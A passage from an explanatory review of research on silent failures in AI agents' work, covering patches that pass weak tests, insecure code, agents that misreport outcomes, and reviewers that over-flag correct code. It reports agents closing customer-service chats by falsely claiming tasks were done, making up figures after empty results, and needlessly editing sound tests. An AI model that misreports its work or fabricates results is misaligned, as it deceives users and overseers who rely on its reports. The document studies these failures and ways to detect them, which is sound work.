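Another comparison in the same study shows how much harder the task is when the model has to search for the documents. With everything in the prompt, GPT-5 mini performed about as well as GPT-5. The researchers also ran GPT-5 mini in three standard agent programs that had to find documents through database queries and a search tool. The best of these scored 25% on search and 11% on resolving. It is hard for an agent to write a good search query for a problem it doesn't know exists. However, these programs were designed for tasks with a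 clear goal, and a better one might score much higher.

Three people tried cases that had been shortened from more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000 by removing the irrelevant documents and summarising the rest. They averaged 71% on identifying the problem, and one scored 46%, so even the shortened cases aren't trivial.

PROBE hides one problem at a time. *TIDE* (2026) extends PROBE's method to workspaces with four to six problems, and adds a second setting that is much closer to silent failures in code. The researchers took snapshots of real Python projects that each contained several bugs users later reported. They put the candidate functions, up to 646 of them, directly into the prompt with no bug report or failing test, so the model had to notice the bugs from the code it was given.

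The *TIDE* method adds two things to a plain request. The model works in rounds and is given its earlier findings, so that it looks for something new each time. It also gets templates drawn from solved cases, each of which describes a type of problem and the clues that reveal it. The table shows how well each model identified the problems. Another model graded the closest answer to each real problem, and the score is the average of those grades rather than the share of problems found.

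| Model | Workspace, single pass | Workspace, *TIDE* | Code, single pass | Code, *TIDE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 47.9 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 17.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 43.0 | 70.1 | 13.3 | 21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.5 | 35.8 | 9.9 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 Flash | 32.4 | 50.5 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

The scores on code are very low, even with the improved method. The answer key contains only bugs that users reported, so a model could find other real bugs and get no credit. But that doesn't explain why the models missed the reported ones. None of the four models was among the strongest in December 2026, and current ones would probably do better.

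Running several copies of the model independently didn't help much, because they kept finding the same obvious problems. With GPT-5 mini on the workspaces, ten copies did worse than two rounds of *TIDE*. Asking the model to criticise and rewrite its own list had mixed effects, as research on self-correction would suggest. It raised Gemini's score on workspaces from 43.0 to 58.1 but cut its score on code from 13.3 to 3.6.

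Working in rounds helped mainly on workspaces, and the templates helped mainly on code. On workspaces, rounds alone raised GPT-5 mini's score from 47.9 to 65.9, and the templates added less than two points. On code, rounds alone left it at 10.6, slightly below the single pass, and adding the templates raised it to 17.3. The gain on office documents therefore came mostly from making the model keep looking, while on code the model needed a description of what a bug might look like. The longer warning on ToolMaze similarly helped some agents by listing the signs of a corrupted result.

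## How common are silent failures in agents' work?

Nobody has measured a general rate of silent failure for agents, but some studies report narrower figures. About one in five code patches that had passed their original tests failed stronger ones. In a study of multi-agent systems, three quarters of the failures were silent. Of 15 public research services, 11 responded to at least one plausible mistake with a success code and a wrong or incomplete result. These figures are shares of accepted patches, failed runs and services respectively, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. Fault-injection experiments can't supply a general rate either, because the researchers decide how many faults to plant.

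### Patches that pass their tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. An agent writes a patch for each issue, and the patch counts as a success if it passes the benchmark's tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, ran stronger tests on the 11,041 successful patches by the 30 top-ranked agents at the end of 2025. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the stronger tests.

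To write these tests, the researchers had GPT-5 draft new cases for each issue, then add tests for related lines that the drafts didn't run. GPT-5 also wrote plausible but deliberately flawed patches, then added tests to reject any that still passed. Without the flawed patches, the new tests caught at least one bad agent patch in 198 of the 500 tasks. Using them raised the number to 251, since a test can run a faulty line without catching the fault, as in the shipping example.

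One of the issues comes from Django and concerns how it passes a database password to another program. In simplified form:

```python
# 25 of the agents' patches
env["PGPASSWORD"] = passwd

# The developers' fix
env["PGPASSWORD"] = str(passwd)
```

The original test uses a text password, so both versions pass. If a project stores its password as a number, the first version fails, because Python accepts only text there. The user would see an error, so the failure is silent only when the agent submits its work. This mistake is fairly minor, but when the researchers examined 100 rejected patches by hand, they attributed 47 to wrong logic and 35 to fixes that missed some cases.

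The 30 agents made 15,000 attempts in total, so the same 2,184 patches give three different rates:

| Denominator | Number | Silently wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 15,000 | 14.6 |
| Patches that passed the original tests | 11,041 | 19.8 |
| All failures, loud or silent | 6,143 | 35.6 |

The last row adds the 3,959 attempts that failed the original tests to the 2,184 that failed only the new ones. A developer deciding whether to accept a passing patch needs the middle figure.

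All three rates depend on how good the new tests are. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the same benchmark, rejected only 105 of the 11,041 patches. Stronger tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which their new tests required details specific to the developers' fix. They corrected those tests before arriving at the count of 2,184 rejected patches. Excluding the 53 tasks entirely would lower that count to 1,683, or 15.2% of the passing patches. So 15% to 20% seems a reasonable estimate for these agents, though some wrong patches may also have passed the new tests.

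### Patches that pass but are insecure

Functional tests rarely check security, so a patch can pass them and still be insecure. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave 150 Python security tasks to seven agent frameworks. Of 1,030 valid runs, 170 (16.5%) produced code that passed the syntax and functional checks but had a confirmed weakness. In 39 of the 170, the agent had added a relevant but incomplete defence.

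One task was to repair code that built a shell command from outside input, which lets an attacker run their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the patch passed.

This 16.5% isn't comparable with the 19.8% for SWE-bench because its denominator includes runs that failed the basic checks. The share among accepted patches would be higher. The 16.5% also isn't an estimate for security work in general, because the researchers chose later tasks to find more examples of particular patterns. All seven frameworks ran GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and in 107 of the 170 cases, at least three frameworks had produced the same type of weakness on the same task.

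Bai and colleagues reviewed only the 252 patches that a security scanner or a risk score had flagged, so they would have missed weaknesses in any other patch. Most of the failures in multi-agent frameworks got past an agent assigned to review the work. The reviewing agent usually checked whether the task was complete and rarely noticed the security problem.

### What share of failures is silent?

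*MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which several agents divide up a task, and classed 75.17% of the failures as silent. Missing or underspecified answers made up 47.61% of all failures and wrong facts 27.66%. (These add up to 75.27%, so one of the published figures is slightly off.) The loud failures were mostly empty answers, at 15.96%, followed by exceptions at 6.38% and timeouts at 1.86%. An empty answer doesn't necessarily raise an error, however, and counting them all as silent would bring the silent share to about 91%.

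The high figure partly reflects the type of task. Ma and colleagues' comparisons of accuracy and failures focus on three question-answering systems that run small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A wrong fact in an answer doesn't raise an exception, whereas many coding mistakes cause tests to fail.

The split between loud and silent failures also depended on a model's judgement. GPT-4o-mini sorted the failures by type, and other judges the researchers tried often disagreed about the type. For example, when one system replied that its tools couldn't determine a politician's country, one judge called this an empty answer, which the study counts as loud, and another called it a wrong fact, which the study counts as silent. A user would see neither an empty answer nor a wrong fact, since the system openly admitted that it had failed.

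*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined what agents tell users after they fail, using 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations, and in 616 of those the closing message claimed a task was done when the database showed otherwise. That is 35.6% of failures but only 6.2% of all conversations. (The SWE-bench figure is also 35.6%, by coincidence.) The lower figure matters to anyone who monitors every conversation, because the rarer a problem is, the larger the share of flags that will be false alarms.

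These rates varied widely by setting. False claims made up 47% of failures in the retail tasks and 45% in the airline tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani suggests that this check discourages false claims, though telecom is only one setting and also differs from the others in other respects. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, agents reported success in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs, or 75.8%. The models tested on AppWorld were much older, and the figure leaves out runs in which the agent reported no status.

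A false claim of success has the same result for the customer as a silent failure, but it isn't always silent. Advani would count a run in which a tool returned an error and the agent told the customer that everything was fine, even though the error was an execution signal.

In *MASIF*, Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026) study implicit failures, a much broader category than silent failures. They define an implicit failure as a local error that didn't decide the outcome of the run by itself, and they found at least one in 54.3% of 258 successful multi-agent runs and 75.2% of 1,570 failed ones. The second figure is close to the one from *MAESTRO* but isn't comparable, because *MAESTRO* measured the share of failures that were silent.

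Many of these errors were visible. Failed tool use accounts for 24.5% of them. In the example given, an agent tried to read an audio file as text and got an exception. Agents corrected 20.3% of the errors themselves. Another 17.6% went unrepaired and affected later steps. Those cases are the closest to silent failures, but they may include errors that the agent saw and ignored.

### Services that accept a bad request

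Dip and colleagues tested 15 public research APIs by sending each a correct query and then two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. Ten of the 15 ignored at least one wrong name and returned the unfiltered count with a success code. ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. iNaturalist, which collects wildlife sightings, returned 18,185 instead of 11,212, an error that an agent would find much harder to notice.

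Three APIs also ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, and 6 of the 14 tested for page limits returned fewer records than requested without raising an error. In total, 11 of the 15 APIs had at least one of these faults.

That figure is a share of services, not of requests. An agent that always uses the right filter names will never trigger the most common of these faults. On nine of the APIs, three GPT-5.6 models answered every question correctly when given the correct documentation. When the researchers changed one filter name in the documentation to a wrong one that the service ignores, the models gave a wrong count in 57.8% of runs. Seven open-weight models did so in 89.8%. How often this happens in real work therefore depends on how often the documentation, or the model's memory of it, is wrong, which nobody has measured.

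*SilentProbe* gives a second measurement, for commercial services. Li and colleagues took valid requests to 27 vendors and altered them in ways that a model plausibly might, for example by using a synonym or a different date format. Some vendors understood the altered value anyway. Among the rest, the result depended on how the service had published its rules:

| How the service states the accepted values | Altered requests | Failed silently |
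|---|---|---|
| In a form that a program can check | 111 | 0 |
| Only in a written description | 61 | 44 |

The researchers reached all the vendors through Monid, a company that offers many services through one interface and checks each request against the published rules. Monid's check caught 110 of the 111 requests in the first row before they reached the vendor, so the zero in that row shows that automatic checking works, not that those vendors handle mistakes better. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. They tested only cheap, read-only services available through it, so 44 of 61 isn't a rate for commercial APIs in general.

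They also examined 2,501 public API descriptions and found that only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters had any rule that a program could check. Many of the others, such as search phrases, accept almost anything, so they won't all cause silent failures. A better sign of risk is that 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one rule only in prose.

Whether agents trigger these failures depends heavily on how a tool's filters are described. The description of one service's "department" filter listed only one of at least 17 accepted values, "executive". Twelve models made 88 attempts to search for other departments, and every attempt used a value the service didn't recognise and got zero results. For two filters whose descriptions listed more of the accepted values, 9 of 178 attempts failed this way. None of 355 calls to two other vendors did.

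A different problem arose with one of those vendors, whose description of a car search mentioned only "used or new". When the task called for certified pre-owned cars, the models therefore searched for used ones in all 23 attempts and got a plausible list of the wrong cars. The response correctly matched the request, so comparing the two could not have caught the error.

Agents also handled the empty results badly. The agent tried another value in only 11 of the 94 runs that ended with zero results, and it never found the right one. In 41% of those 94 runs it told the user that there were no matches, and in 12% it made up a figure.

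### One assistant over eight weeks

Benchmarks and one-off requests can't show how long a silent failure lasts or who finds it. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a nightly digest, and sends the results to its owner by chat. In eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something failed but every automated check passed. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. The system had 4,286 unit tests, but people found roughly 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing problems such as a shallow digest.

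In the longest case, the Mac's security settings blocked both backups to an external disk and the tools Wu was using to diagnose the problem. The tools returned nothing, which the system recorded as normal.

Four incidents belong to a class that Wu calls "fail-plausible", in which the system turns an error into a believable text. The clearest example happened in stages:

1. A malformed character in a saved web page cut short a request to a language model.
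2. The request failed with error code 400.
3. A logging function printed the error message to the channel where the next program expected the model's findings, so that program saved the error as a finding.
4. A second model call, which was supposed to look for themes in the findings, received a list of error messages. It wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.)
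5. The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

There was no crisis. The failure began as a loud one, with an error code, and became silent when a program stored the error message as data. The model then used that message as its material, whereas the agents in the *PlanBench-XL* experiment never reused a value after a loud failure. Wu's main fix was to send log messages to a separate channel. In one of the four incidents, a simple backup script filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it, though no model had invented anything.

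This is useful evidence that such failures can persist in a heavily tested system, but the numbers don't generalise. Wu built and runs the assistant, and classified the incidents with Claude. Claude had also helped build the system and drafted the paper. No independent person checked the classification. The study includes only failures that got past the tests, so the tests were bound to look ineffective. It also leaves out failures that raised an error, so it can't show what share of all failures was silent.

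The count also omits failures that nobody has noticed, so an owner who read the output less closely would have recorded fewer silent failures, even if the assistant had failed just as often.

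## Why do agents flag too much, and what does that do to precision and recall?

On TEBench, agents flagged about a third more items than the developers had changed, and 58% of their flags were wrong. An agent may flag too much because it acts on too little evidence, or because it can't tell sound items from faulty ones. In the second case, requiring more evidence mostly makes it miss more faulty ones. When real problems are rare, even an accurate agent can raise more false alarms than true ones.

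### Counting flags on TEBench

Suppose $A$ items are truly affected by a change, and an agent flags $F$ items, of which $T$ are right. Precision is $T/F$ and recall is $T/A$, so

$$\frac{R}{P} = \frac{T/A}{T/F} = \frac{F}{A}$$

Dividing recall by precision gives the number of flags per affected item, so a ratio above 1 means the agent over-predicts. An agent that flags 15 tests when 10 are stale has a ratio of 1.5, whether 6 or 9 of its flags are right.

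These are the averages over the seven configurations that Shang and colleagues tested.

| Type | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Flags per affected item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking | 53.4 | 68.2 | 1.28 |
| Stale | 31.1 | 42.2 | 1.36 |
| Missing | 63.5 | 45.3 | 0.71 |
| All | 42.2 | 55.9 | 1.32 |

Overall recall exceeded precision by 9 to 18 points in every configuration, which Shang and colleagues interpret as a shared bias towards over-prediction. The pattern reverses for missing tests, which the benchmark scores by file. An agent that adds ten tests to the right file gets one correct flag and no wrong ones. The 0.71 means agents added tests in fewer files than the developers did, but doesn't show how many tests they wrote.

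The identity holds exactly only if the percentages come from counts pooled over all tasks. Shang and colleagues don't state how they averaged, but their figures are consistent with pooling. For comparison, they ran a simple program that flags tests that call changed code. It made over 39,000 wrong flags at a precision of 2.0%, which implies about 800 correct flags. Its recall of 66.1% then implies about 1,200 items in the answer key. The developers changed an average of 4.6 test methods per task, or about 1,440 in all, and counting new tests by file should reduce that to roughly 1,200.

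It is less clear how the benchmark assigns a wrong flag to a type. The program's precision on the three types was 1.7%, 1.6% and 1.0%, and its overall precision was higher than all three. Some wrong flags must therefore count under more than one type, because otherwise the overall precision would lie between the lowest and highest of those figures. This makes the ratios for the separate types rough, so the overall ratio of 1.32 is the safest to use.

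### Most of the excess comes from small tasks

In 81 of the 314 tasks, the developer changed a single test method. Agents changed about 3.6 per task on these, and their precision fell to 13.6%. These two figures are not quite consistent. The published F1 of 22.7% implies a recall of about 69%, which would mean agents changed about 5 methods for each one the developer changed. The 3.6 may leave out some kinds of edit.

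Either way, these tasks account for much of the over-prediction, even though they contain only 81 of the roughly 1,200 affected items. Without them, the overall ratio would fall from 1.32 to between 1.05 and 1.15, so on the other tasks agents flagged only slightly more items than the developers changed.

Shang and colleagues conclude that agents can't adjust the scope of their edits to the task. That may be true, but the prompt also encouraged every agent to find something to change. In addition, a task counts as small if the developer made only one edit. Some developers will have overlooked other tests that needed work, which makes their tasks more likely to fall in this group. An agent that found those tests would appear to be over-predicting.

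A ratio near 1 wouldn't mean the flags were right, either. If a random quarter of the agents' flags were removed, the ratio would be about 1, but precision would still be 42%.

### Rare problems make for low precision

The agents' recall ranged from 53.3% to 58.7%. The simple program found more of the affected items than any agent, but it made about 125 wrong flags per task, compared with about three for the agents. In a project with 1,000 tests, three wrong flags would be a false-alarm rate (the share of sound items that get flagged) of about 0.3%. The agents are quite selective by that measure, but their precision is still only 42% because so few tests need attention.

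Precision depends on the base rate $b$, the recall $R$ and the false-alarm rate $f$. Among $N$ items, $bN$ have the problem and $(1-b)N$ don't, so the agent makes $bNR$ correct flags and $(1-b)Nf$ wrong ones:

$$P = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)f}$$

If a project has 1,000 tests and 5 are stale, an agent that catches 80% of the stale tests and flags 5% of the sound ones makes 4 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones, for a precision of about 7%. If it flagged only 1% of the sound tests, it would make about 10 wrong flags and its precision would be about 29%. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to flag no more than 0.4% of the sound tests.

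The same arithmetic applies to real detectors. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) describes a detector for statistical models written as code, where a wrong assumption raises no error. It flagged 88% of the buggy programs and only 2% of the correct ones. But if 5 programs in 1,000 were buggy, 82% of its flags would be false alarms.

This effect doesn't show up in studies that use equal numbers of sound and faulty items. Their precision figures apply only where half of the items are faulty. Recall and the false-alarm rate are more useful, because a reader can combine them with a realistic base rate to calculate precision.

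### A low threshold or poor discrimination?

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two weaknesses. It assumes that every item looks more or less suspicious to the agent, and that the agent flags those above some threshold. Faulty items look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). If suspicion is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, then

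$$d' = z(R) - z(f)$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. Changing the threshold raises or lowers recall and false alarms together and leaves d′ alone. Only better discrimination raises d′.

In the example with 5 stale tests in 1,000, going from 5% false alarms to 1% while still catching 80% takes a better detector. The first agent has a d′ of about 2.5. If it simply raised its threshold, it would miss more stale tests:

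| | d′ | Recall (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 2.5 | 80 | 5 | 7 |
| Same agent, higher threshold | 2.5 | 56 | 1 | 22 |
| Better agent | 3.2 | 80 | 1 | 29 |

Kraishan's detection rates (91.3% for loud failures, 58.8% for silent ones and 26.8% with no fault) imply a d′ of about 1.98 for loud failures and 0.84 for silent ones, though Kraishan didn't calculate d′. With a d′ of 0.84, a randomly chosen corrupted result would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one only 72% of the time.

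These agents had a low threshold for reporting a problem, since they flagged more than a quarter of the sound results, and they were also poor at telling sound results from silent failures. With a threshold high enough that they flagged only 1% of sound results, they would catch about 7% of silent failures.

These values are rough. Kraishan scored fault-free trials at their midpoint but corrupted trials at the point where the fault occurred, and agents may comment more at some points than at others. Some complaints about sound results may have been reasonable remarks about unexpected data. The 95% confidence interval runs from 18% to 37% for the no-fault rate and is even wider for the silent-failure rate. But the loud and silent values share the same baseline, so problems with the baseline can't explain why one is so much higher than the other.

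### Why models reject correct code

In code review, a model flags a problem by rejecting the code. Researchers can measure false alarms by asking a model to judge code that works. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a written requirement and a short Python program, without letting them run it. Each program had a correct and a buggy version. One prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement. Another also asked the model to explain any rejection and fix the code.

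The table shows their results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Correct code rejected, verdict only (%) | With explanation and fix (%) | Buggy code accepted, verdict only (%) | With explanation and fix (%) | d′, verdict only | d′, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 2.6 | – |
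| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

(GPT-4o accepted no buggy code under the longer prompt, so its d′ can't be calculated. The paper also gives 70.7% elsewhere for its rejections in that setting.)

Under the longer prompt, every model rejected more of both the correct and the buggy code, but d′ barely changed in the four models where it can be compared. The request for a fix therefore seems to have lowered the threshold for rejecting code without much changing how well the models tell good code from bad. Jin and Chen similarly describe the prompt as a way to control bias rather than to raise accuracy.

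The same study also sorted 4,190 wrongful rejections by the reason the model gave. In 48.2% the model claimed an error in the logic, often without giving an input that would show it. In 14.1% it cited a requirement that nobody had stated, in 13.2% it claimed a mistake at a boundary (such as `<` where the model wanted `<=`), and in 11.7% it misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. So the models were mostly reporting bugs that weren't there, and a developer can't dismiss such a report without checking it.

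Models also invent requirements when they write tests. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) compared tests written with and without the task's written rules. Without the rules, a model told to test edge cases had to guess the right behaviour, and its tests rejected correct code in 33% of checks, compared with 0% when it had the rules. The paper warns that an agent would then "repair" correct code to match the wrong guess. An agent updating tests after a code change often has no written rules either and must infer what the developer intended.

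Asking for an explanation makes a model reject more good code, even though reasoning usually helps, partly because of the order in which the model answers. Jin and Chen's prompts ask for the verdict first, so the explanation comes too late to change it. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) varied the order for three models reviewing hardware designs written in Verilog. Asking for the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Asking the model to trace the logic step by step after the verdict lowered accuracy by about a point. In one response, Gemma 4 gave the verdict "correct" and then accurately explained why the design was buggy.

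Order can't be the whole explanation. In a later study, Claude Haiku 5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and could think before giving its verdict, but asking it for an explanation and a fix still raised its wrongful rejections from 10.8% to 18.6%. The request for a fix may lead the model to search harder for problems.

### Do newer models still flag too much?

That study is *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026), a replication. Six current models, mostly small, fast models such as GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reviewed the same programs under the same prompts. They rejected much less correct code than the older models, and this rejection rate fell further as Farrag corrected the answer key.

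| Reviewers and labels | Verdict only (%) | With explanation and fix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9 | 60.7 |
| Farrag's six models, original labels | 14.9 | 20.3 |
| Farrag's six models, after a first check of the labels | 10.6 | 16.0 |
| Farrag's six models, after removing "correct" programs with defects | 3.7 | 5.9 |

The last two rows also include Java programs. Measured against the final labels, the models accepted about 1% of buggy programs with either prompt, which gives a d′ of about 4 for both. The newer models are far better than the older ones at telling buggy programs from correct ones, and the longer prompt still mainly shifts the threshold for flagging a program.

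The corrections show how easily a true finding can be mistaken for a false alarm. After the first check, 79 programs still labelled correct turned out to fail on valid inputs. Farrag found 39 of them by systematically searching rejected programs, and in 29 of those cases a model that rejected the program had named the defect. Jin and Chen used the same programs, so some of the rejections they counted as wrongful were probably justified too. But Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected, so programs that every model accepted may contain more defects, and the lowest rates may be slightly too low.

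Mahmud's benchmark has 114 hardware designs, each in a correct and a buggy version, and most of the bugs are real mistakes made by language models. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but the share of correct designs they rejected ranged from 2% to 59%. The table shows seven of the models, and its last two columns apply the base-rate formula.

| Model | Bugs missed (%) | Correct designs rejected (%) | Precision if half are buggy (%) | Precision if 5% are buggy (%) |
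|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 98 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9 | 5.3 | 95 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 11.4 | 90 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0 | 13.2 | 88 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 28.9 | 77 | 15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3 | 41.2 | 64 | 9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8 | 58.8 | 63 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 looks usable on the benchmark, where half the designs are buggy, but if only one design in 20 were buggy, six out of seven of its rejections would be wrong. The models' reasons also resemble those in Jin and Chen's data, including misapplied rules of the language and unstated requirements about timing or coding style.

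Asking the same model several times didn't help. For each of three models, Mahmud took the majority of five answers, and accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. Voting can't average out the errors because they are systematic, and over 90% of the designs got the same verdict all five times.

High recall can also make a model that rejects almost everything look better than it is. Mahmud checked the explanations and found that 94% of the correct rejections named the real defect, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini each had eight or nine correct rejections based on a defect that didn't exist.

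Model size does not reliably predict how accurately a model flags problems. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had better F1 and recall in code review than the larger Sonnet 4.6. In Farrag's study, the larger models did better. Under the longer prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labelled correct, while Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

Even a frontier model with tools can reject correct code. Farrag had Codex CLI, running GPT-6.2 Astra at medium reasoning effort, review 300 HumanEval programs with permission to run code. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 labelled correct, or 18.2%. Some of those 26 may have had real defects, because the labels came from the first check. More worryingly, in 168 of the 171 runs where the agent used commands, it wrote its own fix first and ran only that, never checking whether the original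 program failed. All 171 runs ended in a rejection.

Over-flagging isn't universal. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) tested models on code reviews that go through several rounds of discussion and revision. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had fairly balanced precision and recall, while Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 were conservative and missed many defects. He, Wang and colleagues tested patch judges without a reference fix, and these also erred towards approval. The results for their plain Opus 4.8 agent give a d′ of about 1.4, with a high threshold for flagging.

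Task size may explain the difference. A short function with a written requirement is easy to inspect line by line, so a model can always find something to question. In a whole project, a bug can be in a file the model never opens. Agents on TEBench both missed more than half of the stale tests and made more than two wrong flags for every right one.

### What developers do with the flags

Evidence from ordinary projects is harder to interpret because nobody knows how many real problems the code contains. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 review comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex left on 341 Python projects. Developers acted on 37,512 (71%) of the 53,086 comments that agents had not resolved themselves.

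That measures precision indirectly and probably overstates it. A comment usually counted as acted on if someone marked the discussion as resolved, but people can also do that to dismiss a comment they disagree with. Many comments concern names or documentation rather than bugs. But some of the ignored comments may have been right. The researchers also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments, where the most common explanations were that the suggestion was wrong or that the developer had made the choice deliberately. Flagging a developer's deliberate choice is similar to flagging an unstated requirement, since in both cases the reviewer assumed a rule that the project didn't have.

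### When are extra flags worth checking?

Suppose it costs $c$ to check a flag and $L$ to leave a real problem unfound. At precision $P$, a reviewer checks $1/P$ flags on average for each real problem, so the checking pays off if

$$\frac{c}{P} < L, \quad\text{or}\quad P > \frac{c}{L}$$

If a check takes 10 minutes and an undetected stale test eventually wastes 5 hours, checking the agent's flags saves time on average whenever precision is above 3.3%. The agent with 7% precision is well above that threshold, with about 13 checks, or a little over two hours, for each stale test it finds.

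But flags can be worth checking on average even when some of them aren't. That agent flags 5% of the sound tests, while a stricter version flags 1%. The looser threshold adds about 41 flags and finds 1.2 more stale tests, so each extra find takes about 35 checks, or nearly six hours, which is more than the 5 hours it saves. The reviewer should prefer the stricter threshold here, even though checking all the flags from the looser one still saves time overall. If a missed problem wasted 50 hours, as a security hole might, the looser threshold would be better.

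A flag is more useful when it comes with an explanation or a fix that can be checked. In Farrag's study, when the models correctly rejected buggy code under the longer prompt, model judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted bug, and 93.1% of the proposed fixes passed the task's tests. If 10 programs in 100 were buggy, asking for an explanation and a fix would add about two false alarms and supply about nine working fixes. Most developers would probably accept that trade, but a program that reads only the verdict would get the extra false alarms without using the explanations or fixes.

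False flags do more harm when the agent acts on them instead of reporting them. On TEBench a flag is an edit, so a wrong one alters a test that the developer had left alone. Among the fixes that Farrag's models proposed for code labelled correct, 17.5% failed the tests or didn't run. Those failures are easy to detect. But a needless edit that weakens a sound test while leaving it passing creates a new silent failure, which someone can notice only by reading the edit. Frequent false alarms can also wear out reviewers, as both Mahmud and *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness* warn, and people who have learned to ignore warnings will ignore the true ones too.

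Tool results are often much quicker to check. When a value is in doubt, an agent can usually repeat a read-only call in a second or two, and in Kraishan's experiment the second call would have returned the correct value. Repeating a call takes so little time that it could be worthwhile even if only one repeat in a hundred finds a real fault. Repetition doesn't help when the tool returns the same wrong value every time, as the people-search service did with the filter it couldn't read. The agent then needs a different query whose result would change if the filter had been ignored.

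## Can a silent failure be made visible?

Many silent failures can be made visible by running an extra check whose result would be different if the failure had happened. The check can be another query to a tool or another run of a test on different code. In November 2026, Dip and colleagues used extra queries to cut wrong answers from 74.0% to 1.7% across seven open-weight models, though mostly by getting the agents to answer "unknown". The methods for stale tests are less mature. They can show that a test doesn't check some behaviour, but a person still has to decide whether it should.

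### A count that has to add up

SilentGuard, which Dip and colleagues built, is part of the harness. It checks tool results against rules that any correct API must satisfy, and its main rule concerns counts. If 150 records in a catalogue meet condition A and 60 of them also meet condition B, then the other 90 must meet A but not B.

Now suppose the API ignores B. The agent asks for records that meet A and B and gets 150, which looks plausible. SilentGuard then sends two more queries, one for A alone and one for A without B. The first returns 150, and so does the second, because the API ignores B there too. Since 150 + 150 is not 150, at least one of the three counts is wrong.

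With more conditions, SilentGuard repeats the check for each one:

$$N + M_i = T_i$$

$N$ is the count the agent received, $T_i$ is the count with condition $i$ left out, and $M_i$ is the count with condition $i$ reversed. Each condition requires two extra queries. An earlier version checked only the last condition, so it missed filters that the API ignored elsewhere in the request.

If a count fails the check, the harness sends the same request again in case the fault was temporary. If the count fails again, the harness removes the number and prompts the agent to try a different query or answer that the count is unknown. It also rejects any final answer that doesn't come from a query that passed. After two rejections, the harness answers "unknown" itself.

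### Why a warning wasn't enough

Dip and colleagues tested this on 36 tasks that ask how many of 400 catalogue records meet two or three conditions. The catalogue returns only a count, so the agent can't check a filter by reading the records. There are six types of fault, and each repeats on every call.

| What the harness does after a failed check | Wrong answers under a fault (%) | Range across models (%) | Correct answers with no fault (%) |
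|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no check) | 74.0 | 32–87 | 84.9 |
| Warns the agent | 70.1 | 19–87 | 86.3 |
| Warns, and the prompt allows "unknown" | 18.2 | 0–59 | 83.5 |
| Withholds the number | 1.7 | 0–4 | 84.9 |

The warning alone achieved very little, although the agents noticed it. In runs with an earlier version of the warning, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but the agents still gave a number. The tasks asked for an answer in the form `count=<n>`, so some models may have treated a number as required. That would explain why permission to answer "unknown" helped so much.

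However, allowing the agent to answer "unknown" did not help without evidence. When the prompt warned about unreliable APIs and allowed "unknown" but came with no check, 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

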